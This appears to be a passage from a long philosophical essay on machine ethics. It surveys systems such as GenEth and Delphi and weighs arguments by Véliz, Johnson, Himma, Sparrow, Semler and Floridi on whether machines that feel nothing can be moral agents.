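The group's test with human participants raises the same issue. They asked 153 people how likely they were to make a criminal choice in four scenarios, and measured how risky the choice seemed to them, how bad they felt about it, and how honest and humble they were. They fitted the model to half the data and used it to predict the other half. The full model predicted better than versions that used only moral, rational or emotional factors. It succeeded in predicting when people will break the law, but the original aim was to build a machine that behaves better than people do.

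Pontier and Hoorn had already suggested that an AI medical adviser should follow a strict ethical code, but that morality could have less weight in a companion robot or game character, partly because audiences may find morally perfect characters boring.

The agent in Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo's *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* estimates how much pride, shame, joy or distress each plan would bring, and prefers plans it expects to bring positive emotions. In their example, Max wants a chocolate but can get one only by stealing Mary's. If honesty matters more to him, he gives up the goal, but if he expects enough pleasure from the chocolate, he may steal it anyway. These emotions are the agent's own, at least in the sense that they influence its choice, whereas the emotion words in a Hokkaido search are evidence of what other people think. The program records each emotion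 as a type, an intensity, a cause and a target.

### Principles learned from ethicists

Pontier and Hoorn chose their weights themselves. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives principles from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. Anderson and Anderson had earlier proved that weights alone cannot capture how duties relate, so the program looks for thresholds.

One example is a car that can take over from its driver. For each case, an ethicist says which option is better and rates, in whole numbers, how far each option satisfies or violates the relevant duties. GenEth subtracts one option's numbers from the other's. It starts with a principle so general that it approves every comparison, then raises the minimum for each duty until the principle excludes all the wrong answers. If this also excludes a right answer, GenEth adds an alternative clause to cover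 it.

GenEth derived a principle with five clauses from six driving cases. Under one clause, roughly, the car should take over to keep within the speed limit unless this would make serious harm to people much more likely. The car should therefore take over from a driver who is speeding for no apparent reason, but not from one who is rushing a passenger to hospital. Anyone who questions the decision can trace the clause back to the cases that produced it, whereas the Hokkaido programs can show only the posts they counted.

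Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions on driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medicine, and responding to patients who refuse treatment. The ethicists' answers matched GenEth's 123 times out of 140 (88%), and on every question most of the ethicists chose the same answer as GenEth.

These figures make the system look somewhat better than it is, because 60% of the questions were cases it had learned from, and one of the five ethicists, who agreed with GenEth every time, worked on the project. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The test measured whether the program and the ethicists chose the same action. Anderson and Anderson call it an "Ethical Turing Test", although nobody had to tell a machine from a human.

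The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment. Pontier and Hoorn chose this problem because they thought medical ethics had relatively high consensus. A program's agreement with one book on six cases therefore does not show that it would satisfy ethicists in general, even within medical ethics.

Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that deciding not to act also has moral significance. Software that can take over from a car's driver, for example, cannot wait for ethicists to agree before it either does so or leaves the driver in control. Anderson and Anderson's rule works better for a system that only gives advice, which can report the disagreement and leave the choice to someone else.

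### Delphi and the 1.7 million judgements

Unlike GenEth, which needs an ethicist to describe every case in numbers, Delphi accepts ordinary sentences. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities first released it in 2021, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes its later, peer-reviewed form. The researchers started with an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on general text and common-sense questions, then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations.

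The judgements came from four existing datasets, the largest of which supplied about 1.5 million. Most of the people who made the judgements were educated, white and American. A typical entry pairs a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", with a judgement, such as "it's bad".

Delphi can respond to combinations of words that nobody has judged before. It outputs "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" if the bear is killed to save a child, and "it's wrong" again if the bear is killed to please a child. A Hokkaido program would need to find bloggers who had written about each of these cases. Context does not always help Delphi, though, as when it output "it's rude" for "throwing a meat ball".

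Delphi matched the human judgements on 92.8% of the Norm Bank examples it had not seen in training. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, matched them 79.5% of the time without being shown any examples. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this is not evidence that a specially trained model would still beat a general one.

The test also favours Delphi because its questions come from the same collection as the training data, so they have the same style and were judged by the same kinds of people. The 92.8% shows how well Delphi predicts what these Americans would say about situations described in this way, but not how well it would do with other people or longer descriptions.

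### The dispute over Delphi

The public found other weaknesses within days of the first release. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labelled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements with little difficulty. The website gained a disclaimer, and visitors later had to tick three boxes before they could ask anything.

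Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the researchers were also concerned that the early version struggled with unlawful acts. For example, being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light.

Errors like these might disappear with more training. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argues that the project would be mistaken even without such errors, and calls any such system "unsafe at any accuracy".

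Some of their objections are about the data. The descriptions came partly or wholly from Reddit, much of it from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Many of the judgements have little to do with morality. Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, but doing so is careless about your health rather than unethical. Short descriptions also leave out context, and Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

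Delphi's researchers said that they were modelling what people think, without endorsing it. Talat and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that a system that outputs "it's wrong" has made a moral judgement, whatever its makers intended. They also deny that average opinion can stand in for ethics, because ethics develops through debate and dissent. A model trained on typical opinions from 1900 would have called it improper for married women to have careers, and it could not have taken part in the arguments that changed people's minds.

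Jiang and colleagues answer several of these points in their 2025 article. They describe Delphi more narrowly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants, and say that publishing the judgements does not mean endorsing them. They admit that Delphi has pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness. They also defend mixing moral and social norms, citing psychologists who argue that there is no coherent distinction between the two. This is a fair defence of including rudeness but not of including soy milk, since advice about allergies is neither a moral nor a social norm.

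Jiang and colleagues appeal to the philosopher John Rawls on the use of average opinion. In 1951 Rawls proposed collecting many people's judgements of moral cases and looking for patterns, and they see Delphi as a large-scale version of this. Rawls later thought that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles of justice and popular judgements correcting each other. The researchers accept this and say that Delphi supplies only the bottom-up half. They also tried two hybrids that add top-down constraints.

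This concedes much of what the critics said about averaging. It doesn't settle whether Delphi describes moral views or prescribes them. On that question, Talat and colleagues seem right about Delphi but wrong about such systems in general. An opinion poll reports moral views without telling anyone what to do. Delphi would work like a poll if it output "most of the Americans we asked would call this wrong". But it outputs "it's wrong", and Jiang and colleagues still call the Norm Bank a "textbook", a name that doesn't fit a record of people's opinions.

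### Emotion and advice from one language model

Delphi scored 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000 judgements. Training on the rest added about six percentage points. This result helps to explain how today's general-purpose language models work, because Delphi probably had most of what it needed before its moral training began, although many of the questions may also have been easy.

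A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous number of documents. The message "My sister 'forgot' my birthday again. Whatever. Should I still lend her my car?" contains no word from a typical emotion lexicon. But people have written many messages like it, and others often reply that the writer sounds hurt. A model predicts those replies more accurately if it has learned what the quotation marks and "whatever" tend to mean. In the same documents, people also give advice, disagree about what sisters owe each other, and explain their reasons.

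Developers then train the model further on answers that people rate highly. Raters tend to like an answer that acknowledges the hurt before discussing the car, so the model becomes more likely to give one. At no point does anyone build an emotion detector and connect it to a moral reasoner. (Whether parts of the network come to represent emotions anyway is a different question.)

Jiang and colleagues' figures for general models fit this account. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, scored 60.2% on the Norm Bank without examples and 82.8% with examples in the prompt. Examples in a prompt do not change the model, so most of the gain probably came from showing it what kind of answer the test required. Some of Delphi's lead over GPT-4 may have the same explanation.

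Combining everything in one model makes it more flexible but harder to check. If Pontier and Hoorn's program gives bad advice about a patient, a person can look at the three numbers for each option and see which is wrong. They can also trace GenEth's clauses back to particular cases. A language model can give reasons for its advice about the car, but it produces those reasons in the same way as the advice.

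### Recognising an emotion and knowing what someone feels

The model replied to the birthday message as if the writer were hurt. She might be, but she might also be joking about a sister she adores, or trying to get out of lending the car. The model has recognised the emotion her words express, which may not be what she feels.

The same gap exists for voices and faces. A flight attendant may smile at a rude passenger, and a man may show no emotion at his wife's funeral. A program that labels the first face "happy" and the second "neutral" has classified both expressions correctly, but neither label shows how the person feels.

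Cultural differences make emotions harder to detect. *Feeling Machines*, a position paper on emotional AI (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025), notes that people in Japan tend to express emotion subtly and that open anger is generally discouraged there. German speakers are more direct, and their restraint does not necessarily mean they lack empathy. A program that learned what anger looks like from one of these groups could miss it in the other, or detect it where there is none.

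More training data would help with cultural differences, but it also matters who supplied the labels, usually people who looked at a face or read a message and said which emotion they saw. A program that scores 95% on these labels agrees with the observers 95% of the time. If they wrongly thought the flight attendant was happy, the program would be marked correct for giving the same answer.

Written tests of emotional intelligence have a similar limitation. A typical question describes a situation and asks what the person in it probably feels or what would help them. The test's designers or a panel of experts decide the correct answer. A language model that does well has shown that it knows a lot about emotions and the situations that produce them. That knowledge is useful for an adviser, but the people in the questions are fictional and have no hidden feelings for the model to detect.

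Users' opinions are even less reliable as evidence of what a system has understood. Chavan and colleagues report that people trust a system more, and tell it more about themselves, when it mirrors their tone or offers comfort at the right moment. They argue that this trust rests on what users project onto human-like behaviour. When people rate a system's advice as caring or wise, their ratings reflect how it came across to them, and they may rate a well-written answer highly even if it is based on a wrong guess about their feelings.

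### How far ethical behaviour can be simulated

The Hokkaido group's 77%, GenEth's 88% and Delphi's 92.8% are hard to compare because each measures agreement with a different group of people, on different questions. Progress is easier to see in what the systems can handle. The Hokkaido programs needed an act that bloggers had written about, and the two rule-based systems needed someone to turn each case into numbers, while a language model can respond to almost any description in ordinary words.

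Programs can simulate quite well how a chosen group of people would judge short descriptions of familiar situations. They are less reliable when the group is divided, as the ethicists were about patients who refuse treatment, or when the description leaves out something important.

In all of these tests, somebody had already noticed what mattered and put it into the question. In GenEth's driving example, someone had supplied the fact that the passenger was on the way to hospital. Besides choosing the right option, a nurse who behaves ethically has to notice for herself, often from very little evidence, that a patient is refusing out of fear, and then do something about it.

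There is also some evidence about how agents act. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, discuss agents that play text-based games. When such an agent is built on a language model, software turns each new situation into text, and the model's output becomes the agent's next action. Swoboda and Lauwaert consider two ways of making these agents behave better, which they call artificial conscience and ethical prompting, and report that agents with either one behaved more ethically than agents with neither.

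Agents in text games do more than give verdicts, because they choose actions that affect what happens next. But the game's author describes its world in words and decides what to mention. For a robot on a hospital ward, simulating ethical behaviour would also include noticing that a patient who says he is fine has not touched his food for two days.

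## The view that a system without feeling only imitates morality

If a hospital robot noticed that a patient had not touched their food and fetched a nurse, it would have done what a caring person does, and the patient would be just as well off. Véliz holds that the robot would still not be a moral agent, because it feels nothing and therefore cannot care whether the patient eats.

She builds her argument on a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without being sad. Her "moral zombies" give to charity, protect the vulnerable, betray friends and commit assaults much as people do, yet they never feel pain, sympathy or guilt. They could clearly do good and harm, as a hurricane can, but she argues that one cannot coherently think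 of them as moral agents. Algorithms are a partial, real-life version, because they do some of the things people do, such as selecting job candidates, but have no experiences.

### The argument step by step

The argument has roughly five steps:

1. A moral agent must govern itself by its own values and answer to others for how it treats them.
2. To have values of its own, a being must be able to endorse or reject its goals, and for that it must care about something.
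3. To answer to others, it must understand what its actions do to them, including why pain matters.
4. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can care about things or understand why pain matters.
5. Algorithms feel neither pleasure nor pain.

If all five are true, algorithms are not moral agents, however well they behave.

Véliz illustrates what rejecting a goal would involve with the software that finds customers for some American for-profit colleges. These colleges sell expensive degrees that leave people no better off in the job market than they would be without one. The software looks for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on adverts for payday loans. A human recruiter could wonder whether this was right and resign, but the software can do neither.

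One might reply that the software is just not clever enough. Véliz answers that a chess program with moral objections to chess could at least switch itself off in protest. She also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so making a program smarter would not make it care. (She cites psychopaths as further evidence, though what they show is disputed.)

In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently. That part of her argument is now dated, because a current language model may refuse to write a misleading advert for such a college, then agree when the user explains that it is for a class on consumer protection. She could reply that the explanation is just another input, and that the model refuses only because its developers trained it to. But parents train children too, so training alone cannot disqualify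 the model. Her argument therefore has to rest on the claim that nothing matters to a being that feels nothing.

Véliz supports this claim by describing how people decide. When they consider hurting someone, they imagine the result, remember what pain is like and flinch. This shows them what is wrong with the act and moves them not to do it. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to step off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie does. Véliz thinks that if the zombie has never felt pain, it is at least unclear whether it moved for the reason the woman gave.

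A person does not need to have felt every kind of pain to sympathise with others. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what other pains are like.

She thinks this lack of feeling also means that algorithms cannot be held accountable. Locking a robot in a cell would only be for show, since a being has to value freedom to be punished by losing it. She also warns that blaming algorithms would let the people who built them escape responsibility. This may be a good reason not to call algorithms moral agents in public, but it is not evidence that they aren't moral agents.

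### What "sadness" means to the emotion search agent

Véliz writes that for an AI that feels nothing, "'values' will be items on a list", perhaps ranked by a number. This is almost literally true of the emotion search agent, which can count the expressions of sadness that follow "someone has killed a man" and output "bad" without knowing what it is like to lose a father. The description fits Pontier and Hoorn's medical program even better, since its values are three duties with numerical weights.

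Véliz also argues that programs can only follow proxies for moral reasons. Software that avoids making people cry will usually behave acceptably, but it will go wrong when a child needs a vaccination. Emotion words are another such proxy. If parents mostly blog about the tears and their own nerves, the emotion search agent will output "bad" for vaccinating a baby. A programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but would then need others, such as one for telling someone that a relative has died. She thinks the exceptions would never run out, because no set of rules can capture all of morality.

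This is a serious problem for the Hokkaido programs, but it is not obvious that feeling would solve it. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) answers a similar argument by saying that if morality cannot be reduced to rules, the problem is how people program machines, not that the machines lack consciousness. A machine that did not work from a set of rules might avoid the problem.

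A defender of the emotion search agent might say that the system does involve feeling, because the bloggers felt something when they wrote. The defender could point to corporations, which some philosophers consider moral agents even though only their members feel anything. But the bloggers aren't members of the program in a similar sense. They don't know it exists, and they have no way to review its verdicts and object.

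### Johnson, Himma and Sparrow

Three other philosophers reach a similar conclusion without starting from pain.

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), starts from a standard account of action. On this account, a person's behaviour is a morally assessable action only if certain mental states cause their body to move, and the movement affects someone it can help or harm. Johnson thinks computers meet all of these conditions except having the mental states. If a computer sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, a change inside the computer has caused an event outside it, and a patient may die.

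She thinks that even if a computer's internal states counted as beliefs and desires, the computer would lack an "intending to act". She imagines two men, John and Jack, who both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her and see a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack does not. The difference is that John freely formed an intention to act.

Johnson admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. Some programs are unpredictable too, but she says we have no way of knowing whether their unpredictability is like human freedom in the way that matters. This argument seems too weak to support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents, because if we can't know whether the two are alike, we can't rule out that they are.

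She does not think computers are morally neutral. Suppose a landmine kills a child years after a battle. The mine did not choose to kill, but it differs from a falling rock because somebody designed it to explode under pressure and somebody buried it. She calls such objects "moral entities" and wants people to assess the designer, the object and the user together. She says the same of programs that learn, because they learn as people programmed them to. On this view, the emotion search agent is part of what its makers and users do.

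In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Kenneth Himma starts from the idea that an accountable agent must know right from wrong. He takes this to involve understanding concepts such as "wrong", grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. For example, someone who understands the rule against murder can see that it forbids setting fire to a person. Himma acknowledges that these conditions don't explicitly include consciousness, but thinks they all presuppose it.

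Himma also argues that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can have experiences such as pride and shame. This argument is more convincing about whether machines can be held accountable than about whether they can have moral knowledge. Delphi applies many rules correctly in clear cases. If it still does not know right from wrong, it must lack something that is not on Himma's list of abilities.

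Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that moral problems belong to particular people in a way that other problems do not. In his main example, Adam has to decide whether doctors should keep treating his father, who is in a coma. If they stop, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps well.

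Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage. Anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, and if the app gets it wrong, Brian is not at fault. But Adam cannot hand over his decision in this way, and any remorse he later feels will be for what he decided.

Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow applies the same thought to moral advice. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has lived through a similar choice and banal on a tea towel. The person can "stand behind" the words because their life shows that they understand what is at stake, and their face and voice show that they are serious. A machine has no such life, and Sparrow finds it hard to imagine guilt ruining a machine or forgiveness transforming it.

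Sparrow concludes that no collection of moral claims could teach a machine to be ethical, whether the claims came from textbooks or from ordinary people's answers. This would rule out Delphi's method as well as the blog search. But a machine without moral authority could still give correct verdicts, just as a banal sentence on a tea towel can be true. The argument is also compatible with the Hokkaido group's planned adviser, since Sparrow accepts that a machine can inform a decision as a book can.

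The four philosophers therefore disagree about what machines lack, and about whether a future machine could have it.

| | What machines lack | Could a future machine have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Véliz | The capacity to feel pleasure and pain | Perhaps, but it might need a body |
| Johnson | Mental states, and intentions formed freely | No |
| Himma | Consciousness | Only if machines can be conscious |
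| Sparrow | A life and a body that would make remorse believable | He struggles to imagine it |

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the best-known argument that imitating a mental process is different from having one. Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to the symbols that come in. To people outside, his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, just as simulating a storm on a computer does not make anyone wet.

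The standard reply is that whether a simulation counts as the real thing depends on the process being simulated. A computer that simulates a person adding 17 and 25 and arrives at 42 has really added them, because addition consists of getting from the numbers to their sum in the right way, whoever or whatever does it. By contrast, a simulated storm is not a storm, because a storm consists of wind and water and the simulation contains neither.

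Morality seems to include both kinds of thing. When Pontier and Hoorn's program scores an option, it really does the calculation. A machine can also have real effects on people, as when software refuses someone a loan. Johnson similarly says that computers affect the world as well as represent it. She thinks this makes it tempting to mistake a model of moral thought for moral thought itself.

Remorse is harder to classify because it is unclear whether it must include a painful feeling. If it must, a program that apologises and avoids repeating its mistake only simulates remorse, as a weather program simulates rain. If recognising a wrong and changing one's conduct is enough, the program might really have it.

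Sparrow's comparison of Adam and Brian gives some reason to think that moral decisions are unlike sums, since it matters who makes a moral decision. But it leaves open whether the decision-maker has to feel anything. We need to know what moral agency consists of before we can use Searle's distinction to decide whether a machine has it or only simulates it. If moral agency includes feeling, as Véliz argues, a program that feels nothing can only simulate it.

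### We cannot observe other people's feelings either

Nobody can observe another person's pain directly. If we accept other people's behaviour as evidence that they feel pain, it may seem unfair to reject the same evidence from a machine.

Véliz admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but says she cannot prove it about rocks either. She therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient. She also argues that algorithms resemble people only in a few tasks and cannot, for example, develop a passion for French comedies. This second argument is less persuasive than it was in 2021, because a language model can now sound enthusiastic when discussing French comedies.

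Her point about bodies has held up better. Human feelings involve racing hearts, sweat and goose bumps, and she suggests that only beings with biological bodies may be able to feel. Steve Torrance's *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* discusses a similar position, the "Organic view", which holds that computer-controlled humanoids lack properties of living organisms that are necessary for full moral status.

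A language model's statement that it is in pain is also much weaker evidence of feeling than a person's wince. When a neighbour winces, the cause is probably the same as when you wince. When a language model outputs "that hurts", another good explanation is that it learned from text written by people who feel pain. This does not prove that the model feels nothing.

Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Sparrow rejects the objection's assumption that we normally infer other people's feelings from their behaviour. He holds that we see the grief in someone's face and doubt it only in special circumstances, such as at the theatre. He thinks we could always doubt whether a machine's output reflected anything inside it, no matter how much output it produced. A machine with an expressive enough body and a place in our daily lives might be different, but he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was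 still a machine.

This may accurately describe when people have doubts, but people can be wrong about who feels what. They may see grief in a robot with a well-designed face and miss the pain of an animal whose face does not move. Torrance (2014) describes a "realist" view on which a being's capacity for satisfaction or suffering is an objective fact, so people can be mistaken about it. The opposing view is that this capacity depends entirely on what people attribute to the being or agree about it.

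For a realist, the objection shows only that we may be unable to tell which machines are moral agents. Feeling could still be necessary for moral agency. But Véliz wants the concept of moral agency to help us decide whom to hold responsible, and a requirement that nobody can check doesn't help much with that.

Behdadi and Munthe, in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), suggest asking instead how far to include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency. Véliz finds this unsatisfying because she thinks that whether we should sue or punish a machine depends on whether it really is a moral agent.

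### Knowing about pain without having felt it

Semler argues that a being can understand why pain matters without ever having felt it. When someone else is in pain, she says, we think about their pain from the outside, and a being that had never felt anything could do the same. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how pain affects their behavior, and that causing pain is bad. It would not know what pain feels like, but she thinks it would know enough to work out its obligations and meet them.

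Semler compares this with a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about the world but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns something new when she first sees red, but Semler says they assume she already had the concept of red.

Some philosophers who think moral agency requires feeling would say that an outsider's concept leaves out something important. In an argument Semler discusses, one of them, Rodogno, imagines a blind person with a device that identifies the colour of everything she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people do, but he thinks she could not grasp how colours make people calm or happy, because this depends on what the colours look like. He thinks someone without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that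 the blind person can still learn that blue calms people, and even why. It would be odd to say she has no concept of blue.

Semler seems to be right on this point, at least if having a concept means being able to use it correctly. But Véliz also argues that a being could know all these facts about pain without caring about any of them. If Hume was right that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally, the being would also need a desire to prevent pain. Véliz thinks that calling software "driven" to achieve a goal is only a manner of speaking, since an agent can respond to a reason only if it feels the pull of that reason.

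Semler replies that desires need not involve feelings. A teacher may want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Likewise, a being that felt nothing could believe that helping a stranger was right, want to do what was right, and help for that reason. Both sides can appeal to Hume. Semler notes that the most popular account of desire, the Humean account, defines a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action, not by any feeling.

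She thinks her opponents mistake what usually happens in people for what has to happen. People sometimes act well without feeling any pull to do so, or while their feelings pull them the other way. For instance, someone may return a lost wallet while wishing they could keep the money.

However, Thea and the person with the wallet can both feel pleasure and pain at other times. These examples show that someone can have a particular desire without an accompanying feeling, but not that a being that had never felt anything could have desires. Thea wants the marker because she wants to share what she knows. Véliz could reply that Thea wants to share it only because some things matter to her, and that nothing could matter to her if she had never felt anything. Semler's case would be stronger with an example both sides accept of something that cares but has never felt anything. A moral zombie cannot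 be that example, because the two sides disagree about whether it cares.

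## The view that functioning as a moral agent is enough

Véliz and Semler disagree about whether a being that feels nothing could care about anything. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think we can recognise some machines as moral agents without settling that question. Their paper *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) defends a concept of moral agency that does not require free will, mental states or responsibility, which they call "mind-less morality". On this functional view, whether something is a moral agent depends on what it does rather than what it feels.

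Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, supports this view with a hospital example. A security camera shows two carers, H and W, who record facts about patients' health, make decisions using old and new information, and change their procedures when treatments fail. Then H kills a patient and W cures one. One carer is a human and the other is a program, but nobody watching can tell which is which. Floridi concludes that anyone who counts the human as a moral agent on this evidence must also count the program as one.

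The example challenges critics to be consistent, since we often decide that a nurse did something wrong by looking at what the nurse did. But the camera might also fail to distinguish a nurse who gives a fatal overdose by mistake from one who does it on purpose, and that difference matters. Floridi accepts that intentions matter, but only to whether an agent is *responsible*. His argument therefore depends on whether something can be a moral agent without being responsible for what it does.

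### Levels of abstraction

A level of abstraction is the set of features an observer considers when describing a system. Someone buying a used car may look at its price and mileage, while a mechanic looks at the wear on its brakes. Floridi thinks that some concepts, including "agent", have no useful definition until we fix such a level. He points out that Alan Turing did this for intelligence by specifying what a judge could observe, a typed conversation, instead of defining intelligence.

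Floridi and Sanders propose three criteria for being an agent at a given level:

- *Interactivity*: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change its state without this being a direct response to an interaction.
- *Adaptability*: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Autonomy in this sense requires very little. In Floridi's examples, a pendulum filmed for 30 seconds is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. A postbox is only interactive, a rock meets none of the three criteria, and Alice, an ordinary human being, meets them all.

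His most instructive example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, with coloured beads in each box for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator takes a random bead from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes the beads used in that game. After a draw, the operator puts back two for each bead used, and after a win four, and eventually Menace stops losing.

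Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose moves, but sees no sign of learning. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at this level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. A third observer, who opens the boxes and reads the operator's instructions, finds that the rule never changes, because the operator always draws a bead at random and only the number of beads varies. At this level Menace isn't adaptable, so it is not an agent.

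Menace itself is the same in all three cases. Floridi accepts this result, and says that people choose levels of abstraction for a reason and must justify that reason. He thinks it is appropriate to leave out the code for most modern software, because users cannot read it.

### The criteria applied to the emotion search agent

The emotion search agent is interactive, since it outputs "bad" if someone types in "stealing money". But it does nothing until the next query, and its rule for turning counts into verdicts changes only when its makers edit it. On this description it is neither autonomous nor adaptable, and therefore not an agent of any kind.

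A different observer might disagree. Suppose a teacher spends several years recording the verdicts of a version that searches the live web. The verdict on "working from home" is "ambiguous" at first, but later becomes "good" because bloggers have started to write about it more cheerfully. The teacher can't see the blogs, so the program seems to have changed its mind by itself.

Floridi gives the similar case of a thermostat that changes colour when something in its surroundings changes. He says it is autonomous at a level that leaves out the surroundings, but interactive and not autonomous at a level that includes them. Similarly, if the teacher could read the search snippets, the new verdict would just be a response to new input.

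It is doubtful that the program is adaptable, even from the teacher's point of view. The teacher's record shows the program's verdicts shifting over time, much as a tournament shows Menace improving, but the criterion requires the system's own interactions to change its rules. Menace plays differently because of the games it has played, whereas the verdict on working from home would have changed even if the teacher had never used the program.

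| What the observer can see | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase and its verdict | Yes | No | No |
| Phrases and verdicts over several years, with live web search | Yes | Apparently | Doubtful |
| The same, plus the snippets found | Yes | No | No |
| The same, plus the program's code | Yes | No | No |

The version that searches a stored collection of blog posts is even less likely to qualify, since it gives the same result for a phrase until someone updates the collection. So the emotion search agent probably fails a test that, according to Floridi, an email filter can pass. The filter learns preferences from its user, so its interactions change how it works.

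The Hokkaido group's planned "conscience", which would record whether people had reacted well to its acts, might do better. It would be adaptable if those records changed its later behaviour, and autonomous if it sometimes told jokes without being asked. A companion robot like this could meet all three criteria even if it felt nothing about having spoiled a funeral.

Current language models are a borderline case. A model's internal settings usually stay fixed during a conversation, but its answers change as the conversation gets longer. A user might say the model has learned a new way of responding, while an engineer might say that fixed rules have received more input.

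The makers of the emotion search agent have published how it works, so there seems to be little reason to ignore this when describing it. But if the agent fails to be a moral agent because its workings are published, then companies could turn their products into moral agents by keeping the code secret and reverse this by publishing it, which would be strange.

Floridi has a partial answer. He says that if we could disqualify an agent by finding a level of description at which its behaviour comes from its designer, neuroscience might one day force us to conclude that humans aren't moral agents either. This is a good reason not to always prefer the most detailed description. But it doesn't settle which description to use when two observers disagree, and whether the emotion search agent counts as a moral agent depends on that choice.

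Fabio Tollon, in Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that "autonomy" does not yet apply to artificial systems at the level of their design, but may plausibly apply at the level of our descriptions of them. The teacher's program fits this view well, because its autonomy consists entirely in what the teacher can't see. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to emphasise what computers lack compared with human moral agents.

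### How an agent becomes a moral agent

Floridi considers an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. He understands evil very broadly, roughly as damaging or destroying anything of value, including information.

Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to judge whether an agent is good or evil. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it. Floridi gives the example of a hospital thermostat that monitors patients. The thermostat is good if it keeps patients' actual well-being within an agreed distance of their desired well-being. An email filter is good if it misfiles no more than an agreed percentage of messages.

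We could set a similar threshold for the emotion search agent, if it counted as an agent at all. The 2015 version reduced opposite verdicts, such as "good" for an act that people consider bad, from about 9% of the test acts to 3%. If we tolerate 5%, the old version was morally bad and the new one is morally good. Both would be good if we tolerated 10% and bad if we tolerated only 2%.

Floridi says that people set the tolerance using their own ethical judgement. Being "morally good" in this sense is therefore rather like passing a safety inspection. It is useful to know that a lift has passed, but this doesn't show that the lift cares about its passengers or tries to keep them safe.

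### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent. But he thinks it can be accountable without being responsible, because by "accountable" he means only that it is the source of something morally good or bad.

Floridi uses several examples to show that we already separate moral agency from moral responsibility. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both, and Floridi describes him as "a moral agent without responsibility". Search-and-rescue dogs save lives, although for them it is a game. Parents judge small children's behaviour morally before the children are old enough to be responsible for it.

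These examples support him less than he suggests. Oedipus is an adult who understands what he has done, which is why he blinds himself. Parents who tell a toddler that hitting is wrong are usually trying to help the child learn why. The dogs are more like machines in this respect, but many people would say that a dog can save a life without being a moral agent.

Floridi also has a practical argument. Large teams write software using components of uncertain origin, and some programs change themselves as people use them, so we can't always trace the harm they do to a particular person. He wants us to be able to identify the program as the source of the harm and deal with it directly. Depending on how bad the harm was, we could modify, isolate or delete the program, much as antivirus software treats an infected file, and this would not be a punishment.

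He insists that none of this excuses the program's creators, which partly answers Véliz's worry that they would escape responsibility. But the comparison with the river raises a problem, because we don't need to call a river a moral agent to build higher banks.

### Do the criteria admit too much?

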